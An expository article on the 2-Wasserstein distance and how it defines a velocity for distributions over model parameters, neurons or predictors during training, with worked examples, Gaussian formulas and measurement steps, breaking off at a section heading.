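# The 2-Wasserstein distance as a measure of how fast a distribution over model parameters or predictors changes

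## Background: learning as a moving distribution, and the distance between two distributions

The 2-Wasserstein distance, written W₂, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, based on how far probability mass has to travel to turn one into the other. It comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began in 1781 when Gaspard Monge studied how to move earth at the lowest cost. Machine learning researchers use W₂ to describe training. A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, usually start at random values, so they have a probability distribution that shifts and changes shape during training. W₂ measures how much this distribution changes between two moments, and dividing by the time between them gives a speed as the interval shrinks. This speed appears in bounds on how long training must take and on how much worse a model does on new data than on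 its training data.

### Parameters, loss and the training run

A predictor is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns an output, such as a label. A machine-learning model is a family of predictors, and its parameters are the numbers that specify one member of the family. A large network has billions of parameters, which we can treat as the coordinates of a single point θ in a space with one dimension per parameter. The loss L(θ) measures how far the predictor's outputs are from the correct ones. A common choice is the average squared error over the training examples.

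Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step goes the opposite way:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η ∇L(θ_k)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose a predictor multiplies its input by one parameter w, and the only training example has input 1 and correct output 3. The loss is (w − 3)² and its gradient is 2(w − 3). Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, the first step moves w to 0.6, the second moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3. A training run is the whole sequence of steps from the start until the programmer stops it. When η is small, the sequence is close to a continuous path, with training time t = kη after k steps.

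A training run is random because its starting parameters and its batches of training examples are random. Programmers usually draw the starting parameters from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and a number called the seed determines the draw. Computing the gradient over all the training data is slow, so in practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. The gradient from a batch equals the full gradient on average, but each time it differs by a random error called the gradient noise.

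### What the distribution can be

The phrase "distribution over parameters" covers several different objects, and q_t, the distribution at training time t, means something different for each of them.

Most literally, q_t is the distribution of a model's parameters over random seeds at time t. If we train one model on the same data a thousand times, with a fresh seed each time, the thousand parameter vectors at time t are a sample from q_t. At the start of training, q_t is the initialisation distribution, which the programmer chose and can write down exactly. After that, its formula is known only for simple models, and an experimenter has to estimate it from as many runs as the budget allows.

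Gradient noise also spreads the distribution. If every run starts from the same parameters and only the batches vary, q_0 is a single point, and q_t widens as the noise drives the runs apart. Theorists often replace the real noise with Gaussian noise of constant strength, because mathematicians understand the resulting equations well. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (Peyré, 2025), a survey of distributions that evolve in time, describes this noisy gradient descent as a heuristic for the behaviour of stochastic gradient descent. Real gradient noise changes in size and direction across parameter space, so a speed computed for the Gaussian version may differ from that of the actual process.

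A Bayesian prior is a distribution that expresses how plausible each parameter vector is before any data come in. Multiplying its density by the likelihood of the data, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior. The posterior's spread expresses uncertainty about the right parameters, not variation across repeated runs, and the posterior moves when new data arrive, whether or not anyone runs an optimiser. PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a model's error on new data, uses both terms more loosely. Its prior is any distribution the analyst fixes before seeing the data, and its posterior is any distribution the analyst picks afterwards, such as a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters.

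The population of neurons inside one wide network is the odd one out, because it needs only a single run. Peyré takes a network with one hidden layer, whose output for an input z is

G(z) = (1/n) Σ_i v_i σ(⟨u_i, z⟩)

Each of the n neurons has an inner weight vector u_i and an outer weight v_i, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Renumbering the neurons does not change G, so the network is fully described by the distribution that puts mass 1/n on each pair (u_i, v_i), and G(z) is the average of v σ(⟨u, z⟩) over that distribution. These n points lie in the space of one neuron's weights, which has far fewer dimensions than the space of all the weights together. As n grows, their distribution can come close to a smooth density. The convergence theory based on this description covers shallow networks, and Peyré calls its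 extension to deeper ones a largely open problem.

In a single run with a known start and a known order of batches, nothing about the full parameter vector is random. Its distribution q_t is therefore a point mass, with all its probability at one point θ_t, and its "Wasserstein velocity" is just the speed of θ_t. This does not apply to the distribution over the network's neurons.

### Couplings and the two transport problems

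Suppose an experimenter trains a one-parameter model four times. Early in training, the parameter is 0 in two runs and 2 in the other two. Later, it is 1 in two runs and 5 in the other two. To measure how far the distribution has moved, we first have to decide which mass went where. The ordered pairing moves the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 2 to 5, so the squared displacements are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. The crossed pairing moves the mass at 0 to 5 and the mass at 2 to 1, so the squared displacements are 25 and 1, with a mean of 13.

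Mixtures of the two are possible as well. Let a be the fraction of all the mass that goes from 0 to 1. Half the mass starts at 0, so ½ − a goes from 0 to 5. Half the mass has to end at 1, so ½ − a comes there from 2, and the remaining a goes from 2 to 5. The mean squared displacement is

a·1 + (½ − a)·25 + (½ − a)·1 + a·9 = 13 − 16a

with a anywhere between 0 and ½. The minimum is 5, at a = ½, where the pairing is the ordered one. Hence W₂ = √5, or about 2.24.

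Each value of a defines a coupling. In general, a coupling of two distributions q and r is a joint distribution π of a pair (x, y) in which x has distribution q and y has distribution r. At least one always exists, since x and y can be independent. Villani (2009), in *Optimal Transport*, remarks that the independent coupling hardly deserves the name, because x then carries no information about y. In the example, it corresponds to a = ¼ and has a transport cost of 9.

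Monge's stricter version of the problem allows only a map T that sends all the mass at x to one destination T(x), and it minimises the mean cost of moving x to T(x). With equal numbers of equally weighted points on both sides, this restriction does not raise the minimum cost, because some one-to-one pairing is always an optimal coupling. In other cases no such map exists. For example, if a run starts from a known point and gradient noise later spreads it over two places, the starting distribution is a point mass, and no map can send one point to two. Leonid Kantorovich's 1942 formulation minimises over all couplings instead, which allows mass to split. Villani (2008), in the lecture slides *Optimal Transport in Geometry*, notes that under mild conditions some coupling attains the minimum, even where no optimal map exists.

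The point-mass case is also the easiest to calculate. A point mass at c has exactly one coupling with any other distribution r, since all the mass has to come from c. So the square of W₂ is the mean squared distance of r from c, which equals the squared distance from c to the mean of r plus the total variance of r. Because of the variance term, spreading out counts as movement even if the mean stays fixed. For example, if all the runs start at 0 and noise moves half of them to −1 and half to 1, the mean is still 0 but W₂ is 1.

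W₂ depends only on the two distributions, not on the histories of individual runs. In the four-run example, if both runs that began at 0 ended at 5 and both that began at 2 ended at 1, the root mean square displacement of the runs was √13, about 3.61, but W₂ is still √5. W₂ is never larger than the root mean square displacement of the runs, because pairing each run's earlier position with its own later position is one of the couplings that W₂ minimizes over.

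Swapping the weights of two neurons in a network moves the full parameter vector, perhaps a long way, but doesn't change the distribution over neurons. The W₂ distance between the distributions before and after the swap is therefore zero, which seems right because the network still computes the same function.

### The definition, and why it is a distance

For two distributions q and r over points in ordinary Euclidean space,

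W₂(q, r) = ( min over couplings π of ∫ ‖x − y‖² dπ(x, y) )^½

W₂ is the square root of the smallest mean squared displacement over all couplings. Villani's two books, *Topics in Optimal Transportation* (2003) and *Optimal Transport: Old and New*, use this form. Chapter 6 of the second book gives the general version, which allows any power p ≥ 1 of the displacement in place of the square, and any complete separable metric space in place of Euclidean space. Peyré's *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) calls the two books the standard references for the modern theory. Villani credits Kantorovich with starting the subject and calls "Wasserstein space" a "totally inadequate denomination", but the name remains in use.

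Both distributions need a finite second moment, meaning that the mean of ‖x‖² is finite. Since ‖x − y‖² is at most 2‖x‖² + 2‖y‖², this condition makes the mean squared distance finite under every coupling. Gaussian and uniform initialisations satisfy it, and so does any finite collection of runs. The Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, does not, and its W₂ distance from a point mass is infinite. An experimenter could miss this, because any finite sample has a finite second moment even when the distribution it was drawn from does not.

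W₂ is a metric. It is never negative, and swapping x and y in a coupling shows that it is symmetric. If W₂(q, r) = 0, then x = y with probability 1 under an optimal coupling, so q and r are the same distribution. For the triangle inequality, let s be a third distribution. A result that Villani calls the gluing lemma gives random variables X, Z and Y, with distributions q, s and r, such that (X, Z) and (Z, Y) are both optimal couplings. The root mean square of X − Y is at most that of X − Z plus that of Z − Y, and this sum equals W₂(q, s) + W₂(s, r). Since (X, Y) is a coupling of q and r, W₂(q, r) is at most the root mean square of X − Y, and therefore at most W₂(q, s) + W₂(s, r).

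The square of W₂ does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For point masses at 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance is 1 for each of the two steps but 4 from 0 to 2. Musacchio (2023) points out in *Wasserstein distance and optimal transport* that numerical work often uses the squared distance to avoid the outer square root. A solver given a table of squared distances returns 5 for the four runs, where W₂ is √5. A paper may also drop the exponent and write W₂ for the square, so it is worth checking the definition before using any published number. Confusing the two does the most harm when computing speeds. If a point moves at speed s for a short time h, then W₂ = sh, and dividing by h gives s. Dividing the square by h instead gives s²h, which goes to zero as h shrinks, whatever the speed.

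### Brenier's theorem

Kantorovich's problem always has a solution, but it may have several, and none of them need be a map. Yann Brenier proved a stronger result for the case where q and r have finite second moments and q has a density, so that no mass sits on single points or on thinner sets such as surfaces. As Peyré states the theorem, exactly one map T then solves Monge's problem, and it is the gradient of a convex function. On a line, the derivative of a convex function is increasing, so the best map keeps the points in order, as the ordered pairing did above. If T is optimal, exchanging the destinations of two points x and y cannot lower the cost. Expanding the squares turns this into ⟨T(x) − T(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0, which partly explains the theorem. This condition is not enough in several dimensions, where some maps satisfy it without being the gradient of a convex function. The theorem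 covers a Gaussian initialisation, whatever the distribution looks like later in training. A handful of recorded runs has no density, so the optimal coupling may not be unique.

For two Gaussians the optimal map is linear and W₂ has a closed formula. Peyré gives it for Gaussians centred at zero, and different means m and m′ simply add their squared distance:

W₂² = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr( Σ + Σ′ − 2(Σ^½ Σ′ Σ^½)^½ )

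Here Σ and Σ′ are the covariance matrices and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In one dimension the squared distance is (m − m′)² + (σ − σ′)², with σ and σ′ the standard deviations. A distribution that starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 5 and ends with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 has moved a distance of √(9 + 16) = 5.

W₂ grows with the number of parameters, even when each parameter's distribution changes by the same small amount. If a million independent Gaussian parameters keep their means while each standard deviation goes from 0.020 to 0.021, each parameter contributes 0.001² to W₂². Theaggregate W₂ is then 1, a thousand times the change in any one standard deviation. The same W₂ therefore means different things for a small model and a large one, unless the analyst divides by the square root of the number of parameters or rescales in some other way.

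### Comparison with KL divergence and total variation

Learning theory often uses two older ways of comparing distributions from statistics, the total variation distance and the KL divergence. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that q and r assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1, although some authors, including Villani, use a norm twice as large. The KL divergence KL(q‖r) is the average log ratio of q's density to r's, over points drawn from q. It depends on the order of its arguments and is infinite when q puts mass where r has none.

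The W₂ distance between a point mass at 0 and another at a is |a|, so it grows with the gap between them. For any a other than 0, total variation is 1 and KL divergence is infinite, however large the gap is.

| Pair of distributions on a line | W₂ | Total variation | KL(first‖second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point masses at 0 and 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | infinite |
| Point masses at 0 and 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | infinite |
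| Gaussians with means 0 and 1, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Gaussians with means 0 and 1, standard deviation 0.1 | 1 | almost 1 | 50 |
| Point mass at 0; mixture with 99% at 0 and 1% at 1,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two Gaussian rows show how the point-mass case arises as a limit. When both Gaussians have standard deviation σ and their means are a apart, KL divergence is a²/(2σ²), which grows without limit as σ shrinks, while W₂ stays at a. So for a single deterministic run, total variation and KL divergence jump to their largest values as soon as the parameters change, and neither gives a finite speed.

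Total variation is also a transport cost. Villani obtains it from Kantorovich's problem by setting the cost to 1 for mass that moves and 0 for mass that stays, so it doesn't depend on how far the mass moves. If all the mass lies in a region of diameter D, the square of W₂ is at most D² times the total variation distance, so closeness in total variation implies closeness in W₂. The converse is false, as the first row of the table shows.

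The last row shows a drawback of W₂, its sensitivity to outliers. If one run in a hundred diverges to 1,000, W₂ is 100, even though the other ninety-nine have not moved. This happens because W₂ uses squared displacement, which gives rare, large movements a lot of weight. An experimenter with ten runs might see no such outlier, or might see one and get a far larger value.

Unlike total variation and KL divergence, W₂ also depends on the choice of coordinates. Measuring every parameter in units half as large doubles W₂ but does not change the other two. Even with fixed units, doubling a ReLU neuron's inner weight from 1 to 2 and halving its outer weight from 1 to ½ moves the parameters by √1.25, or about 1.12, without changing the network's output. Part of any W₂ distance between distributions over such a network's parameters may therefore come from movement that does not affect the output.

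One remedy is to let q_t be a distribution over predictors instead. The general definition allows this because it requires only a distance between predictors, such as the root mean square difference between their outputs on a chosen set of inputs. Under this distance, the original and rescaled ReLU neurons are at distance zero. So are any two predictors that agree on every chosen input but differ elsewhere, so the result depends on the choice of inputs.

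## Defining the velocity of a moving distribution

If a distribution moves a W₂ distance of 0.2 in half a unit of training time, its average speed over that interval is 0.4. The Wasserstein velocity at time t is the limit of this ratio as the interval shrinks:

s(t) = lim_{h→0} W₂(q_t, q_{t+h}) / |h|

The speed s(t) is a non-negative number with no direction. Santambrogio (2016) points out in *{Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein} Gradient Flows* that the length of a velocity vector is meaningful in a general metric space even though the vector itself is not. Mathematicians call s(t) the metric derivative. Chen and Liu (2026) call it the Wasserstein speed in *Transport along Local Annealing Paths*. Miyaguchi, who built a generalisation bound on it, calls it the Wasserstein velocity.

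The velocity depends on the unit of time. If training time is t = kη after k steps of size η, the velocity per step is η times the velocity per unit of t, so a published velocity is hard to interpret without its unit of time.

### When the limit exists

Suppose q_t puts mass 1 − t on the parameter value 0 and mass t on the value 1. Between t and t + h, a mass of h must move a distance of 1, so W₂ = √h. The ratio √h/h grows without limit as h shrinks, so the Wasserstein velocity is infinite. The total variation distance over the same interval is h, which gives a rate of 1. The Wasserstein velocity is also infinite for any distribution over a few separate candidates whose weights change while their positions stay fixed.

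To exclude such cases, mathematicians work with absolutely continuous curves. The curve q_t is absolutely continuous if there is a function g with a finite integral such that

W₂(q_a, q_b) ≤ ∫_a^b g(t) dt for all times a < b

The limit s(t) then exists at almost every time t, and it is the smallest g that satisfies the condition, except on a set of times with total length zero. *Differentiable maps between Wasserstein spaces* (2020) compares this result to the fundamental theorem of calculus.

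A real training run changes the parameters in discrete jumps, so strictly speaking it does not give an absolutely continuous curve either. Joining each run's successive parameter vectors with straight lines solves this problem and changes little when the learning rate is small.

### The continuity equation

Computing s(t) from its definition requires solving a transport problem for each small h. Describing how the mass is moving at one instant is often easier. A velocity field v_t assigns a vector v_t(x) to each point x, and a run that follows the field obeys dθ/dt = v_t(θ). For gradient descent with a small learning rate, v_t(θ) = −∇L(θ).

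On a line, mass crosses the point x at a rate of q(x)v(x), the density times the speed. The mass between a and b therefore grows at the rate q(a)v(a) − q(b)v(b), which is what enters at a minus what leaves at b. Shrinking the interval to a point gives ∂_t q = −∂_x(qv). In several dimensions the same bookkeeping, done on the faces of a small box, gives the continuity equation:

∂_t q + ∇·(q v) = 0

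Here ∇· is the divergence, the net outflow per unit volume. A finite set of runs has no density to differentiate, so mathematicians also use an equivalent form that needs none. For every smooth function φ that is zero outside a bounded region,

d/dt E[φ(θ)] = E[∇φ(θ)·v_t(θ)]

with both averages over q_t. This is the chain rule applied to each run and then averaged.

In one dimension, the continuity equation determines v wherever the density q is positive. Let F_t(x) be the mass to the left of x. Integrating the equation from −∞ to x gives ∂_t F = −qv, so v = −∂_t F/q. If mass crosses a sparse region of density δ at a rate r, it must move at speed r/δ, and the region adds r²/δ per unit of width to the mean squared speed. The velocity is infinite in the two-point example because mass crosses a gap of density zero.

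In two or more dimensions, many velocity fields produce the same q_t. The lecture notes *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) illustrate this with a standard Gaussian in the plane. The field v = 0 keeps every point still, while v(x, y) = (−ωy, ωx) rotates the points around the origin at angular speed ω. The Gaussian's density is constant on each circle around the origin, so the rotation doesn't change q_t. The mean squared speed of the rotating particles is ω²E[x² + y²] = 2ω², but the W₂ distance between the distributions at any two times is zero, so the Wasserstein velocity is also zero.

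### The smallest velocity field

The root mean square speed of the mass under a field v_t is its norm:

‖v_t‖ = ( ∫ ‖v_t(x)‖² dq_t(x) )^½

Luigi Ambrosio, Nicola Gigli and Giuseppe Savaré proved a theorem connecting this norm to the Wasserstein velocity. Let q_t be an absolutely continuous curve of distributions with finite second moments. Every field v_t that satisfies the continuity equation for q_t has s(t) ≤ ‖v_t‖ at almost every time. Equality holds for exactly one such field, which is a limit of gradients of smooth functions. Conversely, if a field satisfies the continuity equation and its norm has a finite integral over time, the curve is absolutely continuous.

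If each run follows the field for a short time h, it moves by about h v_t(θ). W₂ never exceeds the root mean square displacement of the runs, so W₂(q_t, q_{t+h}) is at most about h‖v_t‖. Dividing by h gives the inequality.

Equality holds if the runs' movement is an optimal coupling over each short interval. When q_t has a density, Brenier's theorem gives an optimal map T_h from q_t to q_{t+h}, and the field we want is the limit of (T_h(x) − x)/h. T_h is the gradient of a convex function and x is the gradient of ‖x‖²/2, so (T_h(x) − x)/h is a gradient for every h. The limit may be too rough to be the gradient of a smooth function, so the theorem is stated in terms of a limit of gradients.

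Uniqueness follows from a right angle. Suppose we add to v a field w that leaves q_t unchanged, like the rotation above. Setting the left side of the averaged continuity equation to zero gives E[∇φ·w] = 0 for every φ, so w is orthogonal to all gradients and to their limits. If v is such a limit, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖v + w‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖w‖²

All the velocity fields that generate a given curve of distributions have the same gradient part and differ only in how they circulate mass without changing the distribution. Adding any such circulation to the gradient part increases its norm. *Differential forms on Wasserstein space and infinite-dimensional Hamiltonian systems* (2008) calls the gradient part the velocity of minimal norm.

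To find the smallest velocity field for a known density, we can look for a function φ that satisfies −∇·(q∇φ) = ∂_t q and take v = ∇φ. Theorem 2.11 of *A Lagrangian approach to totally dissipative evolutions in Wasserstein spaces* (2023) shows that if we move the mass along this field for a short time h, the W₂ distance between the result and the true q_{t+h} shrinks faster than h. For plain gradient descent, the field −∇L is already a gradient, so s(t) is the root mean square of ‖∇L‖ over q_t, provided that this is finite.

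Any field that generates the curve gives an upper bound on s(t). A lower bound comes from any smooth quantity χ(θ) with a bounded gradient whose average we can track. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the averaged continuity equation gives

s(t) ≥ |d/dt E[χ]| / ( E[‖∇χ‖²] )^½

If χ is one coordinate of θ, its gradient has length 1, so the distribution moves at least as fast as the mean of that coordinate. Chen and Liu use the same argument over a whole interval to bound a path's length from below.

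### Gaussian distributions

For Gaussians we can calculate all of this exactly. To move a Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ to one with mean m′ and covariance Σ′, try the map

T(x) = m′ + A(x − m)

where A is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. Such a map is the gradient of a convex quadratic function. By the converse of Brenier's theorem, which *Statistical optimal transport* also proves, any map of this kind is optimal if it carries the first distribution to the second. The covariance after the move is AΣA, so we need AΣA = Σ′. The solution, for an invertible Σ, is

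A = Σ^{−½} (Σ^½ Σ′ Σ^½)^½ Σ^{−½}

as one can check by multiplying out. Each point moves by m′ − m + (A − I)(x − m), and the mean squared displacement is

W₂² = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(AΣA) + Tr Σ − 2 Tr(AΣ)

Replacing AΣA with Σ′, and Tr(AΣ) with Tr (Σ^½ Σ′ Σ^½)^½, gives the earlier closed formula for W₂ between Gaussians.

Applying its one-dimensional version, W₂² = (m − m′)² + (σ − σ′)², to q_t and q_{t+h}, dividing by h² and letting h shrink gives

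s(t)² = (dm/dt)² + (dσ/dt)²

The Wasserstein velocity of a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ is the Euclidean speed of the point (m, σ) in a half-plane.

For the loss (w − 3)², gradient descent has the velocity field v(w) = −2(w − 3). If w starts from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its mean m and standard deviation σ change at rates dm/dt = −2(m − 3) and dσ/dt = −2σ. These rates are initially 6 and −2, so the speed is s(0) = √(6² + 2²) = √40, or about 6.3. The root mean square gradient at the start is also √40, since E[4(w − 3)²] = 4(9 + 1) = 40.

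For a non-Gaussian distribution on a line, the formula gives a lower bound. The average of v is dm/dt, and the average of v·(x − m)/σ is dσ/dt. Since 1 and (x − m)/σ are orthogonal and have mean square 1, the mean square of v is at least the sum of the squares of these two averages. Estimating a parameter's velocity from only its mean and standard deviation therefore never gives too high a value, apart from sampling error, but the estimate can be far too low. For example, a single bump can split into two while the mean and standard deviation stay fixed, which makes the estimate zero.

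In several dimensions, the smallest field for a moving Gaussian is dm/dt + S(x − m), where S is the symmetric matrix that satisfies SΣ + ΣS = dΣ/dt. Then

s(t)² = ‖dm/dt‖² + Tr(SΣS)

If the parameters stay independent, this reduces to the sum of (dm_i/dt)² + (dσ_i/dt)² over the coordinates.

If the axes of the Gaussian turn, the matrix formula gives an intermediate case between a useless rotation and a real one. Let a Gaussian in the plane have standard deviations a and b along its two axes, and let it rotate about its mean at angular speed ω. Solving for S gives

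s = ω |a² − b²| / √(a² + b²)

The root mean square speed of the particles under the rotation field is ω√(a² + b²). When a = b, the Wasserstein velocity is zero, as before. When a = 2, b = 1 and ω = 1, it is about 1.34, while the particle speed is about 2.24. The two speeds get closer as the Gaussian becomes more elongated, because less of the particles' motion leaves the distribution unchanged.

### The Benamou–Brenier formula

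The velocity came from the distance, but we can also go the other way. In 2000 Jean-David Benamou and Yann Brenier published a formula that recovers W₂ from velocity fields. For a movement that lasts from time 0 to time T,

W₂(q_0, q_T)² = T × min ∫_0^T ‖v_t‖² dt

The minimum is over all curves from q_0 to q_T and all fields that generate them through the continuity equation. The integral is called the action. Some papers multiply it by ½, by analogy with kinetic energy. *A Variational Optimal Transport Operator on Incompressible Flow* (2026) does this, so its minimum for T = 1 is half of W₂².

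We can see why the formula holds by following one particle from θ_0 to θ_T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖θ_T − θ_0‖² is at most T times the integral of the particle's squared speed. The average of the left side over all particles is the expected squared distance under a coupling of q_0 and q_T, which is at least W₂². Every flow therefore has an action of at least W₂²/T. A flow reaches this minimum if it pairs starting points with end points optimally and moves each particle in a straight line at constant speed.

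In the earlier example, four runs move from 0, 0, 2 and 2 to 1, 1, 5 and 5. When T = 1, the ordered pairing moves two runs at speed 1 and two at speed 3, so its action is 5, which equals W₂². The crossed pairing has an action of 13.

Moving every particle along its straight line gives a curve of distributions called the displacement interpolation. If q_0 has a density, S is the optimal map and T is the duration, the particle that starts at x is at (1 − t/T)x + (t/T)S(x) at time t. Before time T, this position is the gradient of a strongly convex function of x, so no two particles meet and one velocity at each point is enough. If no optimal map exists, an optimal coupling gives the straight lines instead.

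Displacement interpolation follows a different path from averaging the densities. Halfway between a point mass at 0 and a point mass at 2, the displacement interpolation has all its mass at 1, while the average has half at 0 and half at 2. The averaging path is the earlier two-point example, which has infinite velocity.

Benamou and Brenier wanted to compute optimal transport numerically. The minimisation is awkward because it involves the product of the unknowns q and v. Santambrogio explains that one can instead solve for q and the flux E = qv. The continuity equation is then linear and the integrand ‖E‖²/q is convex in the two unknowns, so standard convex methods apply.

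### Length and action

The Wasserstein length of a curve is the integral of its velocity:

length = ∫_0^T s(t) dt

The length of the curve from q_0 to q_T is the total W₂ distance the distribution covers, including detours. If we divide the time interval into short pieces and add up the W₂ distances between the distributions at the ends of each piece, the sum is at least W₂(q_0, q_T) by the triangle inequality. For an absolutely continuous curve, this sum approaches the length as the pieces shrink, so the length is also at least W₂(q_0, q_T).

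The action of the smallest field is ∫ s(t)² dt. Writing s(t) as 1 × s(t) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

( ∫_0^T 1 × s(t) dt )² ≤ ∫_0^T 1² dt × ∫_0^T s(t)² dt

The left side is length² and the right side is T times the action. Together,

W₂² ≤ length² ≤ duration × action

Any other field that generates the curve has at least as large an action, so the chain holds for it too.

The W₂ distance between a curve's endpoints equals the curve's length exactly when the curve is a shortest path (a geodesic), even if its speed varies. Length² equals duration × action exactly when the speed is constant and the velocity field is the smallest one that produces the curve, even if the curve is not a geodesic. W₂², length² and duration × action are all equal only for a constant-speed geodesic, known as the displacement interpolation.

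Suppose the earlier Gaussian takes two units of time to go from mean 0 and standard deviation 5 to mean 3 and standard deviation 1, a W₂ distance of 5. It can get there in several ways.

| Movement of (m, σ) | W₂² | Length² | Duration × action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both change together, at constant speed | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| The mean changes in the first unit, the standard deviation in the second | 25 | 49 | 50 |
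| The same two stages, timed to keep the speed at 3.5 throughout | 25 | 49 | 49 |

Training tends to slow down, which makes the action bound loose. In the example with the loss (w − 3)², the point (m, σ) moves straight from (0, 1) towards (3, 0), so W₂ equals the length at all times. The point's speed is √40 e^{−2t}. At T = 1, length² is about 7.5 and duration × action is about 9.8. At T = 5, they are about 10 and 50. The distribution has almost stopped by then, but the duration keeps growing, so the bound gets looser the longer the run continues. Huang and Malik (2026), in *Generative Modeling by Minimizing the Wasserstein-2 Loss*, find the same pattern in a generative model. As their distribution moves towards the data by steepest descent on half the squared W₂ distance, it follows a geodesic at a speed that decays like e^{−t}.

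The action can be infinite when the length is finite. Suppose every run starts at the same point and Gaussian noise alone spreads them along a line, so that their standard deviation is σ = √(2Dt) for some constant D. The velocity is then √(D/(2t)). Its integral from 0 to T is the length, which is a finite √(2DT), but the integral of its square, D/(2t), diverges at t = 0. A bound that uses the action of noisy training from a fixed start can therefore be vacuous solely because of the velocity near t = 0.

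The endpoints of a path put no upper limit on its length, which can be far greater than the W₂ distance between them. Chen and Liu study geometric annealing, which moves from a density b to a density p through intermediate densities proportional to b^{1−β}p^β, as β goes from 0 to 1. In their example, b is a d-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance and all its mean coordinates at −1, and p is an equal mixture of b and its mirror image at +1. Moving half the mass straight from one Gaussian to the other shows that the W₂ distance between b and p is at most √(2d). They prove that the annealing path has a length of at least (√d/8)e^{d/16}. For d = 100, the distance is at most about 14.1 and the path length is at least 647. The path is so long because the region between the two Gaussians stays almost empty throughout, so the mass that crosses it has to move very fast.

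### Moving runs, stationary distribution

The rotating Gaussian may look contrived, but noisy training does something similar. Suppose that over a short time h each run moves by −h∇L(θ) plus Gaussian noise with variance 2Dh in each coordinate. The density then obeys the Fokker–Planck equation

∂_t q = ∇·(q∇L) + D ∇·∇q

Since ∇q = q∇log q, this is the continuity equation with the field

v = −∇L − D∇log q

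The extra term describes the net effect of the noise, which carries mass from dense regions to sparse ones. Because the whole field is the gradient of −(L + D log q), it has the smallest norm of any field that produces the same change in q, and that norm is the Wasserstein velocity. Santambrogio obtains the equation, with D = 1, as a Wasserstein gradient flow.

If the loss rises steeply enough far from its minima, q_t converges to the density proportional to e^{−L/D}. For that density D∇log q = −∇L, so the Wasserstein velocity v is zero everywhere, even though the individual runs keep moving. With the loss (w − 3)² and D = 0.02, the limiting distribution is a Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1. A run then typically moves about 0.002 in a time of 0.0001, an apparent speed of 20, and about 0.0002 in a hundredth of that time, an apparent speed of 200. The run has no finite speed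 because its typical displacement over a time h shrinks only like √h.

Smooth runs can cancel out in the same way. In training with momentum, each run carries over part of its previous step, so two runs can pass through the same parameters in different directions. The average velocity of the runs at each point still satisfies the continuity equation. Averaging can only lower the mean square, and this average field may in turn contain some circulation. Hence

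Wasserstein velocity ≤ norm of the average field ≤ root mean square speed of the runs

and either inequality may be strict.

Real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others, which can leave a circulating field even after q_t has stopped changing. The norm of that field is always an upper bound on the Wasserstein velocity, but it stays positive as long as training continues, even though the velocity is zero.

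## Measuring the velocity of a training process

A researcher who trains a real network has no formula for q_t and must estimate its velocity from saved runs. The steps, in order, are:

1. Choose the space in which q_t lives: parameters, neurons or predictors.
2. Choose a metric on that space.
3. Train from several seeds and save a snapshot of every run at the same training times.
4. Estimate W₂ between neighbouring snapshots.
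5. Divide by the training time between them.
6. Check the method on a case with a known answer.

*Multiscaling in Wasserstein Spaces* (Mattar and Sharon, 2025) describes the ratio in step 5 as the norm of a discrete velocity field, which sends each point of one snapshot along the optimal map to the next. For a finite step, the ratio is at most the average of s(t) over the interval, because W₂ between two snapshots is at most the length of the curve between them. A distribution that moves away and comes back between snapshots therefore appears to stand still. If a measured velocity is higher than the true average over the interval, the error comes from the estimate of W₂.

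### Symmetries of the parameters

Parameters are easy to save, but many parameter vectors can give the same predictor. A hidden layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷, and all of them compute the same function. Rescaling whole layers can also leave the function unchanged, as can rescaling the inner and outer weights of a single ReLU neuron. Multiplying one ReLU layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 moves the parameters a distance of √(9² + 0.9²), or about 9, if the rescaled parameters in each layer form a vector of length 1.

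The order of the units in a layer matters when we compare different runs, but not when we compare a run with its own later parameters, since training doesn't reorder the units. Initialisation usually draws all the units of a layer independently from one distribution, and the training rule is the same for each, so relabelling the units leaves q_t unchanged at every t. A sample of ten runs lacks this symmetry. If two runs found the same solution with their units in a different order, their parameters look far apart.

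One remedy is to define the distance between two parameter vectors as the smallest Euclidean distance over all reorderings of the hidden units. With one hidden layer, finding it is an assignment problem between the units of the two networks. In deeper networks, the ordering of one layer affects the best ordering of the next, so the exact minimum is much harder to find. If the distributions are already invariant under these reorderings, the new metric does not change the true W₂, because we can take a coupling of aligned pairs, relabel both members of each pair with the same random ordering, and recover the original distributions. But it reduces the number of runs needed to see that two distributions are close.

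The same remedy fails for rescaling. If a network has output abz, where z > 0 is the input and the weights a and b are positive, then ab = 1 and ab = 2 give different functions. But we can write their weights (a, b) as (c, 1/c) and (c, 2/c) for any c > 0. These are 1/c apart, so the distance can be made arbitrarily small by increasing c. It is safer to measure distances after fixing the scale, for example by rescaling every neuron so that its inner weight vector has length 1.

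The scale of the weights also affects training speed. Suppose the loss depends only on the product p = ab, with derivative L′(p). Gradient descent then moves (a, b) at speed |L′|√(a² + b²) and p at speed |L′|(a² + b²). The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same predictor, but the parameter speeds are 1.4|L′| and 10|L′|, and the predictor speeds are 2|L′| and 100|L′|. The second network therefore learns fifty times faster at first, but comparing parameter speeds would give a ratio of about seven.

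### A distance between predictors

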